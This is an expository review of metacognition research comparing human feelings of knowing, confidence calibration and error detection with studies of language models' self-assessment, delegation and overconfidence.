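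The familiarity and accessibility accounts are compatible. A person may react to the wording of a question within a second and then revise her feeling of knowing as fragments come to mind. Koriat concluded that people have no privileged access to the contents of memory beyond what they can retrieve. But only the person herself knows which fragments came to mind, so even if she infers that she knows an answer, she may be using evidence that an observer lacks.

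### Comparing a person with the norms

Nelson and colleagues used privileged access in this more modest sense, meaning personal knowledge that someone else might not have. A student who took a geography course, for instance, can take that into account when she judges whether she would recognise the capital of Delaware. The average success rate across all students cannot reflect her own history, so if she uses such knowledge well, her predictions about herself should be better than predictions from the average.

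To find out, the experimenters had each student answer questions until he or she had missed a set number, between 12 and 21. Students then compared their missed questions a few at a time, indicating which answer they were more likely to recognise, and the experimenters turned each student's choices into a ranking. They also ranked the same questions by two measures taken from other people. Normative difficulty was the share of people who had recalled the answer, and the normative feeling of knowing was the average rating from people who had also failed to recall it.

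| Ranking of the missed questions | Mean gamma with the student's later success | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Normative difficulty | 0.38 | 69% |
| Student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Normative feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

The students' feelings of knowing predicted their own success better than other people's feelings did, but worse than each question's overall success rate, or normative difficulty. The advantage of normative difficulty was significant in the two groups that took a multiple-choice test, not significant in the group that identified flashed words, and absent in the relearning group.

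When the experimenters repeated some comparisons, students made the same choice 83% of the time, and most changes involved questions they had ranked next to each other. Careless ranking therefore does not explain the students' disadvantage. Their feelings of knowing were partly mistaken, and other people shared many of the mistakes. A student's ranking correlated 0.41 with the normative feeling of knowing and 0.28 with the student's own later success. Koriat's account would explain this if the same misleading questions make many people think of plausible wrong answers.

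These results show that good discrimination alone does not establish privileged access. A stranger could have used the table of norms to rank a student's missed questions and reached a gamma of 0.38 without learning anything about the student. A student could also produce ratings that discriminated well just by judging how hard each question was for people in general.

Although the norms predicted recognition better, the students' feelings of knowing contained some information that the norms did not. Normative difficulty has an advantage when a test mixes very easy and very hard questions, so Nelson and colleagues also looked at pairs of questions of nearly equal difficulty. For these pairs, the students' feelings had a gamma of 0.34 with their recognition, while normative difficulty had a gamma of only 0.08, which was not reliably above zero. The norms also added information to the feelings,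 because when a student's ranking tied two questions, normative difficulty still predicted which answer the student would recognise, with a gamma of 0.28.

Students might do better if they gave more weight to general difficulty, but they may not know enough about it. Nelson and colleagues cite an experiment by Nickerson, Baddeley and Freeman in which undergraduates who couldn't recall an answer estimated how many other people could. On the fitted line, their estimate was about 48% for a question that 80% of people could answer and about 34% for one that 20% could.

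In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) compared people's predictions about themselves with those of live observers instead of norms. In the study, 106 people tried to answer general-knowledge questions and then predicted which of the missed answers they would recognise. For each person, an observer who had watched the attempts and a judge who knew almost nothing about the person also predicted which answers that person would recognise. The people themselves were the most accurate, followed by the observers and then the judges.

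The observers predicted more accurately than the judges, which shows that some of the evidence is visible. The observers' predictions and those of the people they watched were both related to whether a person had given a wrong answer or none, how long she took before giving up, and how plausible her wrong answers were. The people themselves still predicted more accurately than the observers, which is evidence of privileged access because the observers had seen the same behaviour. This advantage could come from fragments of an answer that the person never spoke aloud, or from facts about her past that an old friend might also know.

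### Language models and a shared sense of difficulty

The same problem arises with a language model that gives higher confidence to the questions it gets right. The model may recognize from its training text that a question is obscure, without any information about its own ability to answer it. Park and colleagues report above-chance scores for models' claims to know trivia answers, but for this reason those scores alone cannot show privileged access.

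In the May 2026 preprint *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting looked for self-knowledge specific to each model. They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each, covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming. Before attempting each problem, the models answered yes or no to whether they could solve it. On five of the benchmarks, they also judged afterwards whether they could have succeeded with less information.

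A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that each model forms a graded estimate of its chances and says yes when that estimate passes the model's own threshold. They used factor analysis to test how well a single ranking of questions from easy to hard could explain all the models' estimates. On the general-knowledge questions, one factor explained about 55% of the variation. When models disagreed about a question, it was often because one said yes more readily in general. The pattern was weaker for academic subjects and law. On mathematics and programming, the data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

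A shared ranking can be accurate, because if the same questions are hard for every model, accurate self-judgments will look alike. One factor also explained about 68% of the variation in the models' actual success on general knowledge. Moran and Whiting checked whether the ranking by self-judgment matched the ranking by actual success, and found a correlation of 0.59. When they removed questions on which at least nine in ten models succeeded or failed together, or gave the same judgment, the correlation fell to 0.23. Some of that fall is expected, since removing the easiest and hardest questions tends to weaken any correlation with difficulty. For judgments made after the attempt on one of the mathematics sets, however, the correlation barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.34.

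Their comparison of pairs of models tests self-knowledge more directly. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it cannot. If each model is judging its own ability, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. Moran and Whiting measured the relationship between these differences in claims and differences in performance with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for the harder mathematics set. Even these small values may have little to do with self-knowledge, because a strong model that usually says yes and a weak model that usually says no will produce a positive tau without either judging individual questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on all but one benchmark.

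The exception was the other mathematics set, where the average was 0.072 and persisted among equally accurate models. It came mostly from pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning. Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models were often solving the problem when they were supposed to be judging whether they could, so their "yes" was based on the result of an attempt. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant relationship, and Moran and Whiting take this as further evidence that the models were calculating instead of using any sense of their own ability.

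Whether to discount these cases depends on the definition. Moran and Whiting require a model to assess its abilities without using them. Human feelings of knowing do not clearly meet that requirement, because on Koriat's account people form them by trying to retrieve the answer and noticing what comes to mind. However, a model that has finished working a problem has an answer to evaluate, so its judgment is closer to confidence in that answer than to a feeling of knowing.

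Moran and Whiting also ran a test that resembles the comparison with norms. They took one typical model for each benchmark, or two for general knowledge, asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this confidence with a consensus, the average of one judgment from every model. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for predicting the typical model's success.

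| Benchmark | Model | Its own judgment | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

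The consensus predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgment did in six of the seven rows, and about equally well in the other. Because the consensus is an average of judgments, its human counterpart is the normative feeling of knowing, which was the worst of Nelson and colleagues' three predictors. The models mostly showed the opposite pattern to students, whose own feelings of knowing predicted their success better than other students' feelings did.

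The comparison is suggestive, but the two tests used different kinds of questions. Nelson and colleagues kept only questions that a student had already missed, while Moran and Whiting left in easy ones, on which a consensus is likely to be right. To match the human procedure, an experimenter would ask a model every question, keep the ones it missed, and have it predict which answers it would pick from a list.

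The yes-or-no format may also have hidden some self-knowledge. Two models that both answer yes might have put their chances of answering correctly at 95% and 55%, but the pairwise comparison treats them as equal. For that comparison, Moran and Whiting used only each model's single most likely judgment, so they could not tell how confident the model was in it. They also acknowledge that some questions became ambiguous when they removed the accompanying passages.

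The models seem to have had more information than their judgments conveyed. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical classifier on surface features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before saying yes or no, such as its length and the number of hedging words. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own judgment did. For law, the classifier's area under the curve was 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model's judgment. Features of the question alone gave 0.662, so some of the classifier's predictive power came from the question itself.

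How a model is asked to rate its answers also matters. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their answers in several ways. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. But harder questions presumably take more effort for any model, so the effort ratings may reflect general difficulty, and the researchers did not test for privileged access.

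### Letting a model pass on a question

A language model has been trained on many human descriptions of knowing and not knowing, so it can produce a convincing one whether or not it is monitoring its own knowledge. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore avoided asking models about themselves and borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their own uncertainty. Experimenters give an animal a task and let it skip trials. If it tends to skip the trials it would have failed, it may be responding to its own uncertainty.

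In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or leave it to a teammate, and the goal is for the two to get as many right as possible. Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on other questions. Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on scientific reasoning and obscure facts. Each model had already answered the same questions outside the game, so Ackerman could check whether it chose to answer the ones it had got right.

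A model could do this by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that other variables explain. These variables included the subject, the length of the question and, for the scientific questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

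Many models still showed a significant relationship between their earlier success and their decision to answer, but it was weak (at most 0.3), and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. The relationship was stronger, at nearly 0.5 for the best model, when Ackerman replaced earlier success with the model's earlier uncertainty (how evenly it had spread its probability over the multiple-choice options). Newer models generally did better. The outward signs of difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as these internal measures, and models sometimes responded to them in the wrong way. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those.

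A model can play this game poorly even if its monitoring is good. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which is a failure of control. Whatever the cause, the models gained little from their self-knowledge. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

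Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the answer it would give. The experimenter tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers after this message with how often they did after a neutral message saying the answer had been lost. The best models changed about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers on both multiple-choice sets in a way that Ackerman could not attribute to a simpler strategy, such as choosing at random. The models that did well in this game were not always those that did well at delegating. Ackerman compares the difference to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows that she knows a word but cannot recall it.

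Ackerman's results and Moran and Whiting's may both be right, although they appear to conflict. Ackerman controlled for how a question looks and how hard it is for people, but a question can be easy for people and hard for most language models, or the reverse. A model that recognised such questions would show a positive partial correlation in the Delegate Game, even if its judgment applied equally well to every other model. This ability would not count in the model's favour in Moran and Whiting's pairwise comparison. An experimenter could test whether it explains Ackerman's results by adding other models' success on each question to the controls in the Delegate Game and checking whether a model's choices still predict its own success.

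## Confidence in answers already given

A quiz contestant who says "Canberra, and I'm 80% sure" is judging an answer they can examine, unlike someone who has only a feeling of knowing. Decades of experiments on such confidence judgments have given people a reputation for overconfidence. Part of that reputation comes from which questions experimenters chose and how they analysed the ratings, and the same problems affect studies of language models.

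### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, pointed out that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three different errors. The first is overestimation, as when a student thinks she got eight questions right but got six. The second is overplacement, or ranking yourself too high relative to others, as when a runner expects to finish in the top half but comes in near the back. The third is overprecision, or being too sure of a belief, even an unflattering one. In Moore and Healy's example, students are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20% of them scored above 5.

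A person can be overconfident in one of these ways and underconfident in another. On difficult tasks, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others.

An experimenter cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision by measuring confidence in a single answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that being too sure an answer is right is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. The experimenter can separate the two by asking people to estimate their total score and then asking how sure they are of that estimate. For example, a student who is certain that she failed an exam she passed has underestimated her score but is overprecise.

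### The hard–easy effect

In the classic experiments, people answered questions with two options, such as whether Rome or New York is farther north, and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). According to the summary in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people were typically right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, about 75% of the time when they said 90%, and about 80% of the time when they said 100%. They were willing to bet money on the answers they called certain, so they seem to have meant "100%" seriously.

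The size of the error depends on how hard the questions are. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported overconfidence on question sets where people got less than about 75% right, and underconfidence on easier sets. In this pattern, called the hard–easy effect, people are less confident when questions are harder, but their confidence falls by less than their accuracy does.

### Selected questions and noisy judgments

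Many people wrongly think New York is farther north than Rome because Rome is warmer, and warmer cities usually lie farther south. In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued that experimenters had filled their tests with questions like this, where a usually reliable cue fails. When they drew questions at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large German cities compared by population, the overconfidence largely disappeared. Juslin reached a similar conclusion in 1993. He also found no hard–easy effect when he varied the difficulty by using more or less familiar topics, which left the cues equally reliable.

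Erev, Wallsten and Budescu raised a different objection in 1994: random error in people's ratings can produce the effect without any bias. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the other half. She gives the correct figure as her confidence two-thirds of the time, and mistakenly gives the other figure one-third of the time.

| Group | Mean confidence | Actual success | Difference |
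|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80% | 90% | −10 |
| Hard questions | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Answers she rates 90% | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| Answers she rates 60% | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| All answers | 75% | 75% | 0 |

She shows a clear hard–easy effect, and her 90% ratings look overconfident, but overall she is neither overconfident nor underconfident.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson identified two further problems with measuring the hard–easy effect in 2000. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who gets every question right can't be overconfident, and someone who is right half the time can't be underconfident. Researchers also use accuracy twice, first to define how hard a set of questions is and then to subtract from confidence. If people do badly on a set by chance, the set looks harder and they look more overconfident. When Juslin and his colleagues controlled for both problems, the hard–easy effect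 almost vanished.

In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out mathematically when the hard-easy effect must appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding it in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model judges its answers as people do.

These objections don't fully explain away overconfidence. Random error of the kind in the table leaves average confidence equal to average accuracy, so it can't explain why people are overconfident across a whole test. Trick questions can explain that, but a person who meets one outside the laboratory is still too sure of her answer. Overconfidence also misleads listeners whatever its cause. Someone who relies on the woman's 90% ratings will be wrong twice as often as expected, even though the woman has no general tendency to exaggerate.

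### Confidence as agreement among one's own thoughts

Koriat's self-consistency model, published in 2012, holds that a person choosing between two answers brings to mind a few considerations, such as facts, associations and hunches. She picks the answer that most of them support, and her confidence depends on how consistently they support it. The model also explains why some questions mislead nearly everyone. People with similar experience draw on much the same considerations, so a question that leads one person to the wrong answer tends to lead others to it too.

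Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer A and that each person samples three. About 78% of people will draw at least two that favour A, and will choose it. On average, 81% of the considerations they sampled will agree with their choice, compared with 71% for the minority who choose B. People who give the popular answer should therefore be more confident than people who give the unpopular one.

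The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If A is right, confidence is a useful guide to accuracy, but if A is wrong, people who make the common mistake will be more confident than those who answer correctly. Koriat found this reversal on questions that most people got wrong, both in general knowledge and in perceptual tasks such as judging which of two lines is longer. He also found that when people answered the same question several times, they were more confident when they gave their usual answer.

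The model fits well with Gigerenzer's objection. A test full of questions like the one about Rome will make people look badly overconfident, because they sample considerations from pools that favour the wrong answer. But researchers infer this sampling from the pattern of confidence and choices, since nobody observes the considerations one by one.

An experimenter can observe a language model's samples. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, asked models the same question many times and calculated the share of responses that matched the most common one. This calculation is much like Koriat's, except that the experimenter counts the samples, and each sample is a finished answer rather than a consideration within one decision.

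Steyvers and colleagues used this agreement to teach models to state their confidence. They measured how often answers at each level of agreement were right, then trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give that figure alongside a single answer. On school mathematics problems, the area under GPT-4.1-mini's type 2 ROC curve rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its expected calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy barely changed, so the gain in discrimination did not come from better answers.

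A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, and the agreement among its answers will then be misleading, as it is for people. One of the tests in the study, TruthfulQA, consists of questions about common misconceptions. After training on other material, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18, although it fell on medical and legal questions. This is only weak evidence, because the rise was not statistically significant and discrimination on the same questions improved. A direct test would use questions that most models get wrong and check whether a model's repeated answers agree more when they are wrong than when they are right.

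### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same five tasks. Participants rated their confidence in every answer and afterwards estimated how many they had got right. In the last three tasks, they also predicted their score after a short practice round, before starting the task itself.

In the first task, 502 people predicted the results of American football games, as did ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, once a week for nine or ten weeks. In the second, 106 people predicted Oscar winners, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did so 15 times each. In the third, which resembled Pictionary, 164 people each guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so 30 times each. The last two were trivia tasks, each with 110 people and four chatbots, which Cash and colleagues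 ran 100 times each. One used obscure facts, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The other used unpublished facts about an unnamed university.

| Task | Participant | Predicted | Scored | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
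| Obscure trivia (of 22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| University trivia (of 30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
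| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, yet after finishing it raised its estimate of its score from about 10 to more than 14. People's estimates became more accurate after the task, with the average error falling from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Oppenheimer explains that people who have just done a task know whether it felt easy or hard, and he thinks chatbots lack this cue.

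The other results are less consistent. Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both trivia tasks, and Sonnet's did in the first. People's estimates did not improve on the obscure trivia, where their final estimates were lower than the score expected from random guessing. Even without a feeling of difficulty, a chatbot could have based its final estimate on the confidence ratings it had just given. Gemini's failure on the sketches may therefore be partly a failure to use information already in the conversation.

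Those ratings did contain some information. Gemini's type 2 area on the sketches was 0.74, not significantly different from 0.79 for people. A model can apparently badly misjudge how many answers it got right and still tend to rate its few right answers higher than its wrong ones. But Gemini had only about 28 right answers in 600, so the 0.74 is imprecise.

Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons between chatbots and people of how far their estimated scores were from their actual scores. The chatbots' estimates were more accurate in 13 comparisons, about equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven. The two Claude models' estimates were more accurate than people's in every comparison, though one of these results was only marginally significant.

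A participant who always gives a sensible typical figure does well on this measure. ChatGPT-3.5's weekly estimates for the football games stayed close to 67%, while people's ranged widely. People's estimates were on average only two percentage points too low, a smaller gap than many of the chatbots had in other tasks. But individual people missed their own score by 16 points on average, compared with 9 for ChatGPT.

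The comparison of discrimination also depends on how the scores are calculated. When Cash and colleagues pooled all the answers from each group, the chatbots beat people in six of 14 comparisons and never lost. When they scored each person or run separately and averaged the scores, the chatbots won four, lost four and tied six. Pooling puts people at a disadvantage because one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%, whereas repeated runs of one chatbot use the scale in much the same way. The individual scores are therefore the fairer test, and they show no general advantage for either side. Most of the scores were also low, except on the sketches. On the obscure trivia, people averaged 0.55 and the best chatbot, Sonnet, averaged 0.66.

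People and ChatGPT-4 tended to be overconfident about sketches of the same words, with a correlation of 0.91. Misleading drawings that suggested the same wrong answer to both could explain this. On the obscure trivia, people's overconfidence did not correlate significantly with that of any chatbot.

### Does a model's confidence follow difficulty?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on questions of varying difficulty and found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. When the researchers told a model to answer as an expert or a layman, or as a person of a particular race, gender or age, its confidence shifted in line with stereotypes while its accuracy stayed the same.

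Asking models for their confidence first, then for the answer in a separate prompt, significantly reduced overconfidence and made their sensitivity to difficulty more like people's. This may be because the model can judge the question's general difficulty without being influenced by an answer it has already written.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they scored 58.6% on average, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Given Merkle's result, we would expect a pattern like this.

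One of the six sets, which Michael and colleagues designed, avoids several of the objections to the human studies. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance. There are no trick questions, and luck cannot make a question look easier or harder than it is. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real chance was 92.0%.

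The models differed widely in how quickly their overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. On Michael and colleagues' measure, 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 means roughly that it does not fall at all. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same whether it had to be right to within 1 year or 20. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The five models sold as reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the other six averaged 0.732.

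The reasoning may have helped, since getting people to consider why they might be wrong is one of the better remedies for human overconfidence. But the reasoning models also tended to be larger and newer, and their makers may have trained them differently in other ways. No people took the life-table test, so it does not show whether the best models' confidence tracks difficulty better than people's does.

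Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, varied the amount of reasoning within each model. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the models also gave a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the setting, which is severe overprecision. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Allowing more reasoning made the ranges somewhat wider but did not consistently improve how often they contained the true figure.

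The models' ranges were still informative. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions to calculate how much to stretch each model's ranges, and on the remaining questions most of the stretched ranges came close to the 95% target. So part of the problem is how the models turn their uncertainty into numbers.

Newer models can also become better at discrimination without monitoring themselves any better. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The type 2 area rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model got right 83% of the questions that the older one had answered confidently and wrongly, but it was almost as confident as the older one about those it still got wrong. The area also rose from 0.708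 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of its predecessor's confident errors, but it was about 8 points less confident in the answers it still got wrong, which looks more like better monitoring.

### From one domain to another

If discrimination is a general ability, someone who can tell her right answers from her wrong ones in history should also be able to do so in chemistry. The evidence on this in people is limited. Cash and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ais and others in which people's discrimination was similar across tasks with similar structures. That finding leaves open how far discrimination carries over to different kinds of tasks.

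The M-ratio's poor reliability makes it hard to tell whether people have one metacognitive ability or separate ones for different domains. In Rahnev's data, its reliability across days was at best 0.42, so the expected correlation between two domains could not exceed about 0.42 even if the same ability lay behind both. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence for separate abilities.

Cacioli's results for models have a similar limitation. When he split the questions into random halves, the models' overall type 2 areas in the two halves had a correlation of 0.87. Between individual subjects, the average correlation was only 0.17, and it was no higher for subjects he had grouped as related. Most models made few errors in any one subject, so chance could account for much of the difference.

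Across the 33 models as a group, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones best on applied and professional questions (mean area 0.750) and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Difficulty does not readily explain this, since the models were least accurate on the applied questions. Individual models' results by subject were too unstable to interpret, because a model's strongest group of subjects in one half of the questions was often not its strongest in the other.

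Changing how a model expresses confidence matters even more. Twenty of the models had also taken a separate test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their discrimination on that test had a rank correlation of 0.00 with their discrimination on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its stated confidence on MMLU had an area of 0.769, one of the better scores. The two tests also used different questions, so the change of format may not be the only reason for the difference.

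Steyvers and colleagues varied the format and the subject separately. Training GPT-4.1-mini to rate its confidence in single answers in general knowledge, academic subjects and mathematics raised its type 2 area from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions, which it had not trained on. On legal questions the area went from 0.58 to 0.63, not a significant change, although calibration improved. They also trained a version to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This did not improve the model's discrimination when it rated single answers, and training on single answers did not help it compare questions, even though the two tasks seem to call on the same knowledge. A version trained on both tasks reached 0.79 on the medical questions, better than the version trained only on the ratings.

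## Detecting and correcting one's own errors

Experimenters ask people how confident they are, but outside the laboratory people usually have to notice their errors without being asked. How quickly they notice depends partly on the kind of error and partly on the evidence they get afterwards. A typist who hits the wrong key may reach for the backspace before she looks at the screen, while an accountant who chose the wrong formula may not find out until the audit.

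### Slips and mistakes

To repair an error, someone has to detect that something is wrong, locate the fault and correct it. A shopkeeper who finds her till £40 short has detected an error but not located it. Once she finds the sale she rang up wrongly, she still needs to know the right price to correct it. If a study counts only corrected answers, its results don't show at which step the other attempts failed.

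In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defines a slip as an action the person did not intend. He explains slips using schemas, which are stored patterns for actions. An intention activates a parent schema for the whole action, and the parent schema activates child schemas for its parts. Several schemas can be active at once, each with its own triggering conditions, so a familiar routine can replace the intended action. For example, a man who means to stop at the chemist's after work may drive straight home.

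The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips, in which a person fails to carry out a plan correctly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. Driving to the chemist's as planned on a day when it is closed is a mistake.

Slips are easier to notice than mistakes because they leave a mismatch between what a person meant to do and what she did. When she makes a mistake, she does what she intended but the plan is wrong, so she needs some other sign of the error, such as a locked door. That sign may come late or never. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, argues that a person's situation contributes to errors at least as much as her psychology does, and that a well-designed setting makes errors easier to detect. For example, an online form can reject 31 February.

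### Corrections that come before awareness

Rabbitt (1966) gave people a continuous series of signals, each requiring one of four or ten possible responses. Their errors, and their corrections of those errors, were 100–150 milliseconds faster than comparable correct responses. The first correct response after a correction was slower than usual.

*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews this and later work. Some corrections came within 10–20 milliseconds of the error, and people made them even when told not to. Nobody can feel a key press, judge it wrong and begin another movement in that time, so the correct response must already have been under way. Rabbitt compared the process to a committee that acts on the first few votes and discovers its error as the rest come in. As this account predicts, people detect fewer of their errors when the signal disappears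 quickly or the next one follows soon, since both cut short their processing of the first signal.

People correct errors faster than they can report them, and sometimes correct errors without noticing them. Electrodes on the scalp pick up two signals that seem to correspond to correcting an error and noticing it. The error-related negativity appears within 100 milliseconds of a wrong response and comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. The error positivity peaks 200–400 milliseconds later, further back on the head. In some experiments, people who had to look away from a suddenly appearing target corrected every wrong glance but noticed only half of them. The negativity was equally large whether or not they noticed the error, while the positivity was clear only when they did.

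Even the later signal varies by degree rather than dividing responses into right and wrong. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people judged brightness under time pressure and then reported whether each answer was right. Payments encouraged them to report errors freely in some blocks and sparingly in others. The reports were consistent with a graded sense of confidence and a movable cut-off for reporting an error, and the size of the positivity varied with that confidence. Someone who reports errors freely will catch more of them but will also call more correct answers wrong, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

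Logan and Crump (2010) separated what skilled typists did from what they reported by secretly altering the text on their screens. The computer corrected some of the typists' errors and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When asked, the typists mostly judged their typing by what was on the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors. Their fingers slowed after real errors, including those the computer had corrected, but not after inserted ones.

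The typists' slowing is somewhat hard to reconcile with the eye-movement research, in which people adjusted their later behaviour only after errors they had noticed. The typists may have noticed an error briefly and then trusted the screen when they gave their report. Logan and Crump concluded that one process monitors the keystrokes and another monitors the result on the screen. In either case, the typists' reports did not reflect all the information that affected their typing.

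### Why immediate error detection needs further evidence

Someone who picks the likelier of two answers and then judges her choice on the same evidence can never rate it below 50%, because if the evidence had favored the other answer, she would have chosen that one. However unsure she is, she cannot believe she was wrong. With four options, her confidence can fall to 25%, but she still cannot rate any other option above the one she chose, so low confidence does not mean she has detected an error.

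Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, state the argument formally. As in signal detection theory, an observer judging whether dots are moving left (−1) or right (+1) receives a noisy sample X, scattered around the true value with standard deviation σ, and answers "right" if X is above zero. If both directions are equally common, her chance of being right is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²))

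Her confidence is 50% when X is 0 and higher for any other value of X. If σ is 1, she answers correctly 84% of the time, and when X is 0.5, she is 73% confident in the answer "right".

Her confidence can fall below 50% if more evidence arrives after she answers, which makes this a formal version of Rabbitt's committee. Suppose that just after she answers "right", a second sample arrives with a value of −1.5. The two samples add up to −1, which favours "left", so her confidence in "right" drops to 12% and she now thinks she was wrong.

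Fleming and Daw's own, more general proposal is that people judge their choices much as they would judge someone else's, using a signal that only partly overlaps with the one behind the choice. Suppose two people watch the dots. The first chooses "right", and the second has to estimate the probability that he is correct. She knows that he is right 84% of the time, so his choice alone makes "right" about 5.3 times as likely as "left". Her own independent sample of −1.5 makes "left" 20 times as likely as "right". Together, these give a probability of about 21% that he is correct.

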